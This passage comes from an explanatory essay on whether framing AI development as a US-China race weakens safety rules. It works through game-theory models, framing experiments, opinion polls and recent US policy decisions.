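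Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 90 percent of the time when both make the same choice, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before. The leader pauses once C reaches about 1, whatever its rival does, because racing would add little to its chances of winning and a lot to the risk. The other state keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7, because cutting safety is its best hope of catching up. If this model describes the United States and China, and the American lead is large, the United States has less reason than China to cut safety.

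Roussel and colleagues assumed that racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing brings none. They based the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. But these forecasts are about advanced AI in general, while the 15 percent in the model represents the extra risk of racing instead of pausing, which nobody has measured.

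### An illustration with numbers

The example below uses invented numbers to show how much depends on W. It simplifies the model of Roussel and colleagues by assuming that if either country races, both face a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A country that races alone wins 80 percent of the time. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of winning. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C.

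A country that races alone has an 85 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, in which case its expected payoff is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − W), or 1 − 0.2W. It loses C the other 15 percent of the time, so its overall expected payoff is 0.85(1 − 0.2W) − 0.15C. The other payoffs follow in the same way. The last two columns of the table set C at 1.

| One country's choice | Payoff | W = 1 | W = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
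| Races alone | 0.85(1 − 0.2W) − 0.15C | 0.53 | 0.649 |
| Holds back, and so does the rival | 1 − 0.5W | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Races, and so does the rival | 0.85(1 − 0.5W) − 0.15C | 0.275 | 0.5725 |
| Holds back alone | 0.85(1 − 0.8W) − 0.15C | 0.02 | 0.496 |

When W is 1, a country does better by racing whether its rival holds back (0.53 against 0.50) or races (0.275 against 0.02). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 0.275 each, although each would get 0.50 if both held back. When W is 0.3, a country does better by racing if its rival races (0.5725 against 0.496) and by holding back if its rival holds back (0.85 against 0.649), which makes it a trust dilemma. The two cases differ only in the value of winning, with the same technology and the same dangers.

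The tipping point is the value of W at which racing alone pays exactly as much as mutual restraint:

0.85 − 0.17W − 0.15C = 1 − 0.5W

0.33W = 0.15 + 0.15C

W = 0.15(1 + C)/0.33

The tipping point for W is 0.91 when C = 1 and 0.68 when C = 0.5. If C is above 1.2, the tipping point is above 1, the highest value W can take, so no winner's advantage is large enough to make racing against a restrained rival worthwhile. This gives some support to Katzke and Futerman, because people who think superintelligence could defeat any army, and therefore put W close to 1, ought to think that losing control of it would be very harmful too.

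The tipping point also depends on the size of the risk. If racing brought a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, the tipping point with C = 1 would be 0.32. A government may therefore race because it thinks winning is worth a great deal or because it doubts the danger, and many politicians appear to do both.

### How a belief can start a race

The calculation uses the true value of W, but governments can act only on what they believe it to be. Suppose W is really 0.3, but one government is convinced it is 1. That government will race whatever its rival does. The rival knows the true value and would have preferred to hold back, but once the other government races, it is better off racing too. Because of one government's mistake, both countries end up with 0.5725 instead of the 0.85 they could have had.

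Believing that the winner gains a large advantage makes restraint harder to justify even below the tipping point. In a trust dilemma, a country should hold back only if it is confident enough that its rival will do the same. With C = 1, it must put the chance of that at no less than 28 percent when W = 0.3, 60 percent when W = 0.6, and 85 percent when W = 0.8. So if a country comes to see second place as worse than it used to, its existing trust in its rival may no longer be enough.

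Scott Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies a W close to 1. The evidence suggests that the real advantage is smaller for income than for military power. Experiments on wording could test whether talk of a race makes people believe the advantage is larger.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list the assumptions that the case for racing needs, including that national security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains a decisive advantage, and that some rival is already racing or probably will. In the example, W represents the first of these and the chance that the rival holds back represents the second. A government that wanted to persuade its public to race would only need to make a very strong case for one of them.

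Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of catastrophe (C) is rising, which would make a pause more attractive. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes that test AI for safety, most of them from 2023 and 2024. This evidence shows that people were worried about AI, but not how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival, which is the comparison that defines C.

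RAND, an American research organisation, has published two related models. Abraham, Kavner and Moon's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) also found that countries tend to race when the first-mover advantage is larger than the perceived risk. When the advantage is smaller, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. In this model, the country that comes second still benefits from adopting AGI, which is consistent with Jeffrey Ding's theory of diffusion. The larger that benefit is, the less there is to gain from coming first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) added risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and found that they could create conditions for cooperation.

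### What happens if nobody races?

In the illustration, two restrained countries still build superintelligence, but more carefully, so one of them wins. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that nobody builds it if both sides pause. Under that assumption, a country that breaks the pause is certain to win if it can control what it builds. It is choosing between no superintelligence and the gamble of building its own, so fear of losing to its rival does not affect the choice.

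On these assumptions, holding back is better if the probability of catastrophe is greater than the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm from catastrophe. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 50 percent. It falls to 10 percent if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

These results favour a pause, but they rely on the strong assumption that "nobody builds it" stays true for as long as the pause lasts. A country may worry that its rival will use the time to prepare, and if both sides expect the race to restart, the fear of losing again affects their decisions. A reader of the post also raised the problem that a leader who hopes superintelligence will cure ageing may personally value winning far more than the country does.

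Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that the race is already under way. In Tan's model, a country can deploy AGI first or let its rival do so. Going first gets it most of the prize, minus the cost of building the system, while waiting gets it little or nothing. A catastrophe would hurt both countries equally whichever one deploys first, so the harm cancels out of the comparison, and even a terrible catastrophe does not make either country more willing to wait.

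In the illustration, too, a country whose rival is already racing gains 0.255W by racing, whatever the value of C. If the rival is holding back, C matters a great deal. Tan and those who see a trust dilemma therefore agree on how to respond to a rival that races, but disagree about whether mutual restraint is still possible, which depends more on politics and verification than on mathematics.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for cases in which countries deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse potential catastrophe enlarges this region, because countries expect to lose from more deployments but remain just as eager to go first. Tan also expects that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, since the prize for winning would be unchanged. The Hugging Face attack helped prompt the calls for a slowdown, and whether the companies actually slow down will be a partial test of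 this prediction.

Beliefs about safety can speed up the race further. Suppose a company thinks its own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80 percent chance. It then believes that going first reduces the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. This reason to hurry is stronger the worse the catastrophe would be, so the people most afraid of AI may race hardest. Amodei's argument has some of this structure, because he expects Chinese projects to be less careful than American ones. If Chinese developers think the same about Americans, at least one side is wrong, but both have a reason to hurry.

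Tan proposes that governments make developers liable for unsafe deployment, or that the winner promise to share the prize. Liability might work for companies within one country, but no court could enforce it against the United States or China. Sharing the prize would have the same effect as lowering W, and if the two sides shared it equally, neither would have a reason to go first. But the promise would be hard to believe, since a country with a decisive advantage could break it.

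### Rivalry without a finish line

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* applies the formula U₁ = m₁ − ψm₂, used earlier to distinguish zero-sum from positive-sum situations, to decisions about safety. Because the rivalry coefficient ψ is greater than zero, a country that pauses to improve safety loses relative security if its rival keeps going. The paper concludes that this creates a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries will cut safety to the minimum they can get away with.

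The formula alone does not support that conclusion. Country 1 controls only its own capability, m₁, and each additional unit of m₁ raises its security by one unit, whatever the value of ψ. It therefore has the same reason to go fast even when ψ = 0, meaning it does not care about its rival at all. Speed looks attractive because the formula leaves out the downsides of going fast.

Suppose a careful programme adds 6 units of capability and a fast one adds 10, but each fast programme also causes 3 units of expected harm to each country. The fast programme gives a country 4 more units of capability and 3 more units of expected harm, so the country chooses it. If the harm were 5 units, it would choose the careful programme. The value of ψ doesn't affect the choice in either case.

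In this formula, stronger rivalry, meaning a higher ψ, makes an agreement to be careful more valuable without making it more tempting to cheat. With a harm of 3 units and ψ = 0, each country gets 6 if both are careful and 4 if both are fast, so each would gain 2 from an agreement. With ψ = 1, each gets 0 if both are careful and −6 if both are fast, so the gain rises to 6. The gain from cheating on the agreement is 1 in both cases.

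A country with a bitter rival that copies its work has more reason to go slowly than a country with no rival. If half of the extra 4 units leaked to the rival, through distillation or published research, the country would lose 2ψ units of security. With ψ = 1 and a harm of 3, it would gain 4 by going fast and lose 5, the harm plus the 2 units of security.

In the illustration, W did change the best choice, because each country's speed affected who won and W was the value of winning. The linear formula has no winner, and a unit of capability is worth the same to a country whether it is slightly ahead or far behind. Hostility between countries is therefore not enough to make cutting safety rational. They also need to believe that there is a finish line, or at least a point at which a small lead becomes much more valuable, and the race frame adds this belief to ordinary rivalry.

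### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when unsafe choices help them win. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company competing with the other for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points in that round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who played Unsafe. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied shared them.

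Playing Unsafe was dangerous only for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Under the 60 percent maximum, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk.

Two players who always play Safe tie, and each gets 50 points from the prize and 9 from the rounds, for a total of 59. Two who always play Unsafe also tie, and each gets 50 + 18 = 68 points but keeps them only if there is no setback, so the average is 68 × (1 − the maximum risk). When the maximum risk is above about 13 percent, that average is below 59, and both players would do better if both played Safe. If both always play Unsafe, each averages 61 points at a maximum risk of 10 percent, 27 at 60 percent and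 7 at 90 percent.

A player could still gain by cheating a little. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum setback risk of 60 percent, that one move carries a risk of less than 7 percent and raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 103. Playing Unsafe in every round would instead lower the expected payoff from 59 to about 49. Small violations would therefore threaten an agreement to play safe more than an open race would.

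Players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants also chose among gambles with different levels of risk, and those who chose riskier ones were no more likely to play Unsafe.

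The small difference between the 10 percent group and the others is weak evidence that risk matters. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

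The clearest pattern was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just done so. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy of copying the other player's last move, which is common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the pattern only after their main predictions had failed, and they warn that it does not prove that one player's move caused the other's.

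The evidence is weaker for the finding in their title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe. Being behind was associated with more Unsafe play only when they let the effect depend on both players' last moves, and then mainly after both had played Safe. That result was statistically significant in one version but not in another.

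Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with AI models as players, in races of two to five companies. Different models behaved very differently, and some could recite the rules but lost track of who was ahead. Presenting the game differently under the same rules could change what a model did. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies, although the model of Armstrong and colleagues might suggest that it would. But the choices of models that lose track of who is ahead are poor evidence for or against a theory of rational choice.

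The human experiment suggests that many people competing for a first-place prize take risks that leave both sides worse off, and that they tend to do so after a rival has. This is harder to apply to states. The setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas a country that loses a race to superintelligence could still suffer from the winner's accident. The game is closer to the situation of a company risking a ruinous product failure than to that of a government fearing a global catastrophe.

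The participants were also individuals with a few pounds at stake, while governments contain agencies and parties with their own interests. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president who faces an election every four years may put party before country. All the participants read the same description of a race, so the experiment cannot show whether describing the same payoffs differently would have made them more careful.

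Two features of the game probably bias its results in opposite directions. The players could not negotiate, threaten or sign an agreement, so they may have raced more than governments would. But they could see each other's last move, progress and accumulated risk, so they may have raced less. The US and Chinese governments cannot see inside each other's laboratories, and in a trust dilemma each would have to hold back without knowing whether the other had.

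## Does the race frame itself change what people choose?

To measure the effect of the race frame itself, researchers need an experiment that changes the wording but keeps the stakes the same, which the laboratory race did not do. If randomly assigned groups read different descriptions of the same situation and their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

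A test of the race frame can easily change the stakes by accident. A Gallup poll found that Americans' support for military AI weapons depends on whether other countries develop them first. People who change their minds on learning that a rival has a weapon are reacting to that fact, and would probably react the same way if told plainly, without the race frame.

### The name of the game

In the best-known experiment of this kind, which did not involve AI, the psychologists Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had pairs of people play seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for real money. Some pairs were told they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", but the rules and payoffs were identical. Players cooperated about a third of the time in the Wall Street Game and about two thirds of the time in the Community Game. Gerlach and Jaeger (2016), in *Another frame, another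 game*, cite this result as evidence that a name alone can double the cooperation rate. The psychologists also asked people who knew the players to predict their choices. These predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors, and the predictors expected the name to matter much less than it did.

Later tests have found smaller effects. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) lists 11 experiments with labels like these. Liberman, Samuels and Ross found a gap of 34.6 percentage points, but had only 48 players. A 2012 experiment with 448 players found a gap of 18.5 points, and a 2020 experiment with 204 players found 10.7. Several others found no reliable difference, and in three of those, players cooperated less under the label that should have encouraged cooperation.

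Most of these experiments compare two loaded names. None of those that compared a loaded name with a neutral description found a statistically significant difference. Critics of the race frame mostly want politicians to describe AI more plainly, and few expect them to call it a community, so a difference in results between "race" and "community" would exaggerate what a speaker could achieve by just dropping the word "race".

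The 2023 article also reports a new experiment in which 188 people in Zurich played in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 points and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to the giver and 1.6 to the group. When people played ten rounds, they gave more if the game was called the "Community Game" than if it was called the "Wall Street Game", where contributions fell steeply. When they made a single decision, the name made no reliable difference.

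A game's name could change what people want, if for instance selfishness feels more acceptable on Wall Street, or it could change what they expect the other player to do. Ellingsen and colleagues separated these explanations in their 2012 experiment by letting one player move after the other. The second player already knows what the first has done, so a name that changed what people want should still have affected the second player's choice. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* reports that the effect disappeared, and that Ellingsen and colleagues concluded the name had worked through expectations.

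*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) supports the same explanation, although it found the opposite effect. Groups gave more under the name "Wall Street", but the difference vanished once the researchers accounted for what players expected of one another. The Zurich results fit this explanation less neatly, because both expectations and a person's general generosity predicted how much they gave, and generosity mattered most in the "Community Game".

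If names affect choices mainly by changing expectations, they should matter most in a trust dilemma. In the earlier illustration, a country with C = 1 and W = 0.6 would hold back only if it thought its rival was at least 60 percent likely to do the same. If race talk lowered its estimate from 70 to 50 percent, it would race, even though the technology, the dangers and the prize had not changed. In a prisoner's dilemma between purely self-interested states, the same drop in the estimate would not change what either state does.

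The players in these experiments were mostly strangers with little besides the name of the game to guide them. Governments have embassies, spies and decades of experience with each other, so one word should influence them less. But as in international politics, both players see the name, and each knows that the other has seen it. When an American president says that "whoever wins AI wins", officials in Beijing hear it too, and may conclude that Washington would not hold back even if China did.

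Talk of nations does not always make people more competitive. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2014) describes a 1974 experiment in which players cooperated more when they believed the game represented "international negotiations" than "economic bargaining". Few people in 1974 would have thought of negotiations as a race, so the harm in the race frame may come more from the idea that one side will win than from the presence of two countries.

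### An arms race in four versions

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, ran the main experiment that applies this method to AI and China. It was an early attempt, published almost four years before ChatGPT. They surveyed 2,000 Americans, all of whom read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A quarter of them, chosen at random, read nothing more. Each of the others read one of three continuations:

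- The nationalist article reported that some leaders in the armed forces and the technology industry wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a security official, who compared China's efforts to the Manhattan Project.
- The war-risk article warned that the two countries might deploy military AI that they could neither understand nor control. It quoted Elon Musk's remark that competition for AI superiority was the likeliest cause of a third world war.
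- The common-humanity article gave the same warning in the same words, but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking saying that AI could be a disaster or, with proper management, a good thing for the whole world.

Everyone then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". Ratings of the second statement are a nearly direct measure of support for safety cooperation.

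The table shows the share of each group that agreed, based on the full answers in *Appendix B* of the survey report. The scores in brackets are averages on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), calculated here excluding people who answered "I don't know".

| What people read | Invest more in military AI | Cooperate with China |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opening about an arms race | 49% (0.62) | 49% (0.55) |
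| Nationalist article | 48% (0.54) | 46% (0.44) |
| War-risk article | 46% (0.43) | 50% (0.61) |
| Common-humanity article | 50% (0.61) | 51% (0.60) |

In *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, Zhang and Dafoe concluded that the articles did little to change people's preferences, except that the war-risk article reduced agreement with more military spending by what they estimated was 27 percent. That figure is most likely the fall in the average score, which drops from 0.62 to 0.43 in the table, or by about 30 percent. The share of people who agreed fell by only three percentage points.

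Even this effect may be partly luck. The experiment made six comparisons, testing three articles against the control group on two statements. If none of the articles had any effect, there would still be about a one in four chance that at least one comparison met the usual threshold for statistical significance. The common-humanity article also gives reason for doubt, because it contained the same warning but barely changed support for military AI. Musk's words about a world war may have frightened people in a way that Hawking's did not, but one experiment is not enough to tell.

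People who read the nationalist article were no keener on military AI than the control group. Their average score was slightly lower, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Their support for cooperation was also lower, at 0.44 compared with 0.55, as critics of the race frame would expect, but that difference could be chance too. With around 430 people in each group giving an opinion, the true effect on cooperation could be anything from a fall of about 0.27 to a small rise. The experiment was therefore too small to rule out an effect larger than the one Zhang and Dafoe did find.

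A bigger problem is that everyone in the experiment saw the race frame. The control group had also read that an "AI arms race" was beginning, and both statements repeated the phrase. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a nationalist argument on people who had already been told about a race. It had no group that read a plain account of two countries developing AI, so it could not test whether the race frame itself changes what people choose.

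Zhang and Dafoe also compared each person's answers to the two statements and found a correlation of −0.05, so someone who wanted more military AI was about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. Among readers of the war-risk article, the correlation was −0.12 (*Appendix C*), which suggests that a few more of them saw the two policies as alternatives. Most people apparently saw no conflict, and recent polls show something similar.

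### Newer experiments

The closest thing to a newer test is *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China* (Lee, Larsen and Wu, 2025). Lee and colleagues reminded some Chinese internet users, chosen at random, of the competition with the United States over AI or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies and strengthened their belief that Chinese companies need data to compete in AI. The effect on willingness to share data was stronger among men and people with a college education, and Lee and colleagues think nationalism explains it.

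Privacy is a safeguard, so this is a case of people giving up some protection when they think about a contest between nations. It is probably better evidence about the race frame than the American experiment, since some people received no reminder. But a reminder of sanctions recalls a real injury as well as framing AI as a contest, and it informed readers who had forgotten about the sanctions or never heard of them. The experiment also measured only what people said about their own data, and someone might share their shopping history for the nation's sake and still want strict tests on a model that could help to make a pathogen.

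Singer (2024) combined survey experiments with natural experiments in Britain, Taiwan and Israel for an Oxford doctoral thesis, *Public Opinion and National Security*, and found that people become more willing to bear economic costs when they face technological competition from an adversary. They might also accept a slower but safer AI industry if they were persuaded that safety was part of national defence. Rivalry could therefore weaken or strengthen support for precautions, depending on whether people see those precautions as patriotic.

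In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a pilot study on the forum LessWrong, 42 participants estimated the chances of four kinds of agreement between the United States and China within the next 100 years. About half of them first imagined being an American president whose advisers recommended an immediate military strike because China's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly. This group gave higher estimates than the other for all four agreements, including 19 percent against 13 for a mutual pause in AI development and 28 percent against 23 for mutual inspections. The participants came from one online community, and they reported what they expected, not what they wanted. Still, vividly imagining where a race could lead may make cooperation seem more likely, as the war-risk article may have made weapons seem less attractive.

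No published experiment seems to have tested whether people judge the same AI safety rule, with the same costs and benefits, differently when it is described as a move in a race with China than when no race is mentioned. The evidence that the race frame changes opinion about AI safety is therefore indirect, and comes from games with other names, one early experiment on military spending and one on data sharing.

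### What people tell pollsters

Polls show that most Americans want their country to lead in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 Americans rated the importance of American leadership from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and 72 percent chose 6 or more. The answers were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China led. People who knew more about AI thought American leadership more important but were no more worried about China leading, so RAND suggested that the worry comes from attitudes to China in general.

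Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found milder opinions among 3,488 adults in June 2026. Pew asked how important it is "for the U.S. to be the world's leader in developing artificial intelligence". Twenty-two percent answered extremely important, 21 percent very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important (Pew Research Center, *Topline questionnaire*, 2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose one of the top two answers (54 percent against 34), and people over 65 were more than twice as likely as people under 30. The two surveys used different scales, so the difference between them does not show that Americans lost interest in leading.

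In the same Pew survey, 36 percent of Americans said that China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent said that the United States was, while a third were not sure. Epoch AI's comparisons of models show the United States ahead. Zhang and Dafoe had earlier found a milder version of this misperception, and warned that exaggerating China's abilities could add to the tension between the two countries. The race frame may therefore spread a mistaken belief about who is ahead as well as an attitude to competition. If people are willing to cut safety because they fear falling behind, that belief could affect their choices more than the word "race" does.

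Wanting to lead is not the same as wanting to lead at any price. RAND asked whether Americans share the White House's view that AI is a contest the country must win, and called the answer "a resounding yes", but its two questions did not mention a price. Other pollsters did:

- Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead as a result, according to Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. More Republicans chose regulation than opposed it. In a survey by the same firm in March 2025, majorities wanted stricter rules at home and also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down.
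- In a Gallup survey that Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, describe, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep its rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Nine percent preferred to develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules.
- The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution, polled 1,040 people in June 2024. Three quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to going as fast as possible to be first, according to TIME.
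- Public First, a research company, got a different answer. It asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development, even if that let countries such as China take the lead. Forty-three percent chose the frontier and 35 percent chose responsible development.

Most of these polls point the same way, and so does another from March 2026. It found that guardrails for AI were more popular than the view that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, Semafor). A coalition of artists and writers whose jobs AI threatens paid for the poll. The Public First result, however, suggests that majority support for rules can change.

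Comparing these polls doesn't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because they also differ in their dates, their samples and almost all of their other wording. The Gallup question, as Vigers and Lall quote it, doesn't mention China, and respondents chose rules by 80 to 9. Public First mentioned China and respondents chose the frontier, but Change Research also mentioned China and respondents chose rules. "Stricter rules" may sound firmer than "responsible development", and "staying at the frontier" sounds less reckless than "as quickly as possible". The careful option in the 2024 poll included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people who feared China had a reason to choose it.

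A deeper limitation of polls that state a trade-off is that all respondents read the same words, so there is no comparison group. The question also includes the premise that rules will or may make their country lose the lead, which is one of the claims in dispute. The answers show how much people would give up for safety if that premise were true. The race frame could work by persuading people that the premise is true, or that second place is a catastrophe, and a poll that gives everyone the same premise cannot detect that.

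### Other countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war, without being told what either proposal would require them to give up. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether the government or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could calculate how much each one added to a proposal's chance of being chosen.

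Proposals that aimed at safety did better by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

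One would expect that pattern if people in the two competing countries were warier of accepting limits on their own government. But China and the United States are also large and powerful, and their citizens might prefer national rules for many things besides AI. Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the content of the proposals but did not vary how they described the contest between countries, so their experiment measures people's preferences but not the effect of the race frame on those preferences.

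### The people who decide

If race talk weakens safety rules, it more likely does so by influencing the people who write laws and run laboratories than by turning the public against the rules. Americans have heard for years that they are in a race with China, and in most polls a majority still chooses the rules. Support might be even higher if nobody had mentioned a race, but with a majority already in favor, public opinion is unlikely to explain the absence of a law.

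Very little is known about how legislators and executives respond to the race frame. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* reports surveys from 2022 and 2023, but a survey of opinions can't show what changes them. Lundgren and Tallberg found that highly educated respondents with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Legislators and executives mostly fit that description, so they may lean the same way, but unlike a well-paid manager, they have to answer for losing a war or an election.

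Officials could be either more or less susceptible to the frame than the public. They have heard the arguments many times, so one more article may not move them. They also see intelligence reports on what China is doing, which should make a slogan less influential. But much of their job is guessing what Beijing will do, and the experiments with named games suggest that words have the most influence on guesses of that kind. Some officials may not believe the frame and use it only because it wins arguments. A test of their beliefs would then find no effect, even though their use of the frame still influenced others.

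Testing members of Congress would be difficult even if they agreed to take part, because there are only 535 of them. If all of them answered, and half saw a version with the race frame and half saw one without it, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 points or more on the scale that Zhang and Dafoe used. The largest effect Zhang and Dafoe found among the public was 0.19 points.

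## Has the race argument weakened AI laws?

Evidence about policymakers has to come from their decisions and the reasons they gave, because researchers can't run experiments on them. Since January 2025, American officials have made several decisions about AI rules while talking about a race with China. The question in each case is whether the race argument changed the decision or only accompanied it.

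### The repeal of Biden's order

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report safety information to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything they had done under Biden's order that conflicted with that policy.

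The replacement order doesn't mention China or a race. Its use of "dominance" implies a rival, but its specific complaint is about "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems. Trump had made that complaint long before, at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, where he promised to cancel Biden's order and ban the use of AI to censor Americans (The Washington Times, 2024). The Republican platform of July 2024 objected that Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" (Fortune, 2024). However, The Washington Examiner reported that some critics thought Biden's order put American dominance over rivals such as China at risk.

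The race argument became prominent only after the repeal. DeepSeek released R1 on the day Trump revoked the order, and it was front-page news a week later. On 27 January David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that R1 proved Trump right to rescind an order that had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Abiri cites this as an example of the race argument at work, but R1 cannot have caused a repeal that Trump had promised 13 months earlier. A general worry about China may have contributed to the platform's language on innovation, but either the complaint about censorship or Trump's dislike of regulation was probably enough on its own. On 31 January he told agencies to find ten existing rules to repeal for every new one they proposed, including in fields where China hardly matters.

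### A plan called "Winning the Race"

The full title of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) begins with "Winning the Race", and its introduction calls winning imperative, "just like we won the space race" (quoted in Time, 2025).

Not all of the plan's recommendations fit its title, "Winning the AI Race". Arbel and Tokson note that it called for cutting red tape, but also for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal guidelines on managing AI risk. Those guidelines are voluntary, so deleting the word "diversity" from them could not bring any model to market sooner. That recommendation continued the older complaint about ideology. Another recommendation could affect speed. The plan urged the government not to direct federal AI money to states with "burdensome AI regulations", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls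 out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*.

The plan also called for more safety work of some kinds. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists evaluations, national security assessments, biosecurity and interpretability (research into how models work internally) among its priorities. A government that wants to use AI in its armed forces has its own reason to want models it can understand and predict. Officials who framed AI as a race therefore supported the precautions they thought would help America compete, and were hostile to those they thought would burden companies.

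### Ten years, then five, then three

Several states have passed their own AI laws, and technology companies complain about having to follow many different sets of rules. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had suggested the idea earlier that month at a hearing called "Winning the AI Race".

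Supporters of the moratorium often used the race argument. Arbel and Tokson quote a trade association leader who called it "important in the race against China", and advertisements with the line "we can't let China get the upper hand". According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), Sacks and Michael Kratsios, another White House technology adviser, supported the measure, and it was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta.

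The Senate removed the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Its opponents included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, worried that the clause would undermine state laws protecting children online and consumers' privacy. She and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some laws, but the deal collapsed during the final night of voting.

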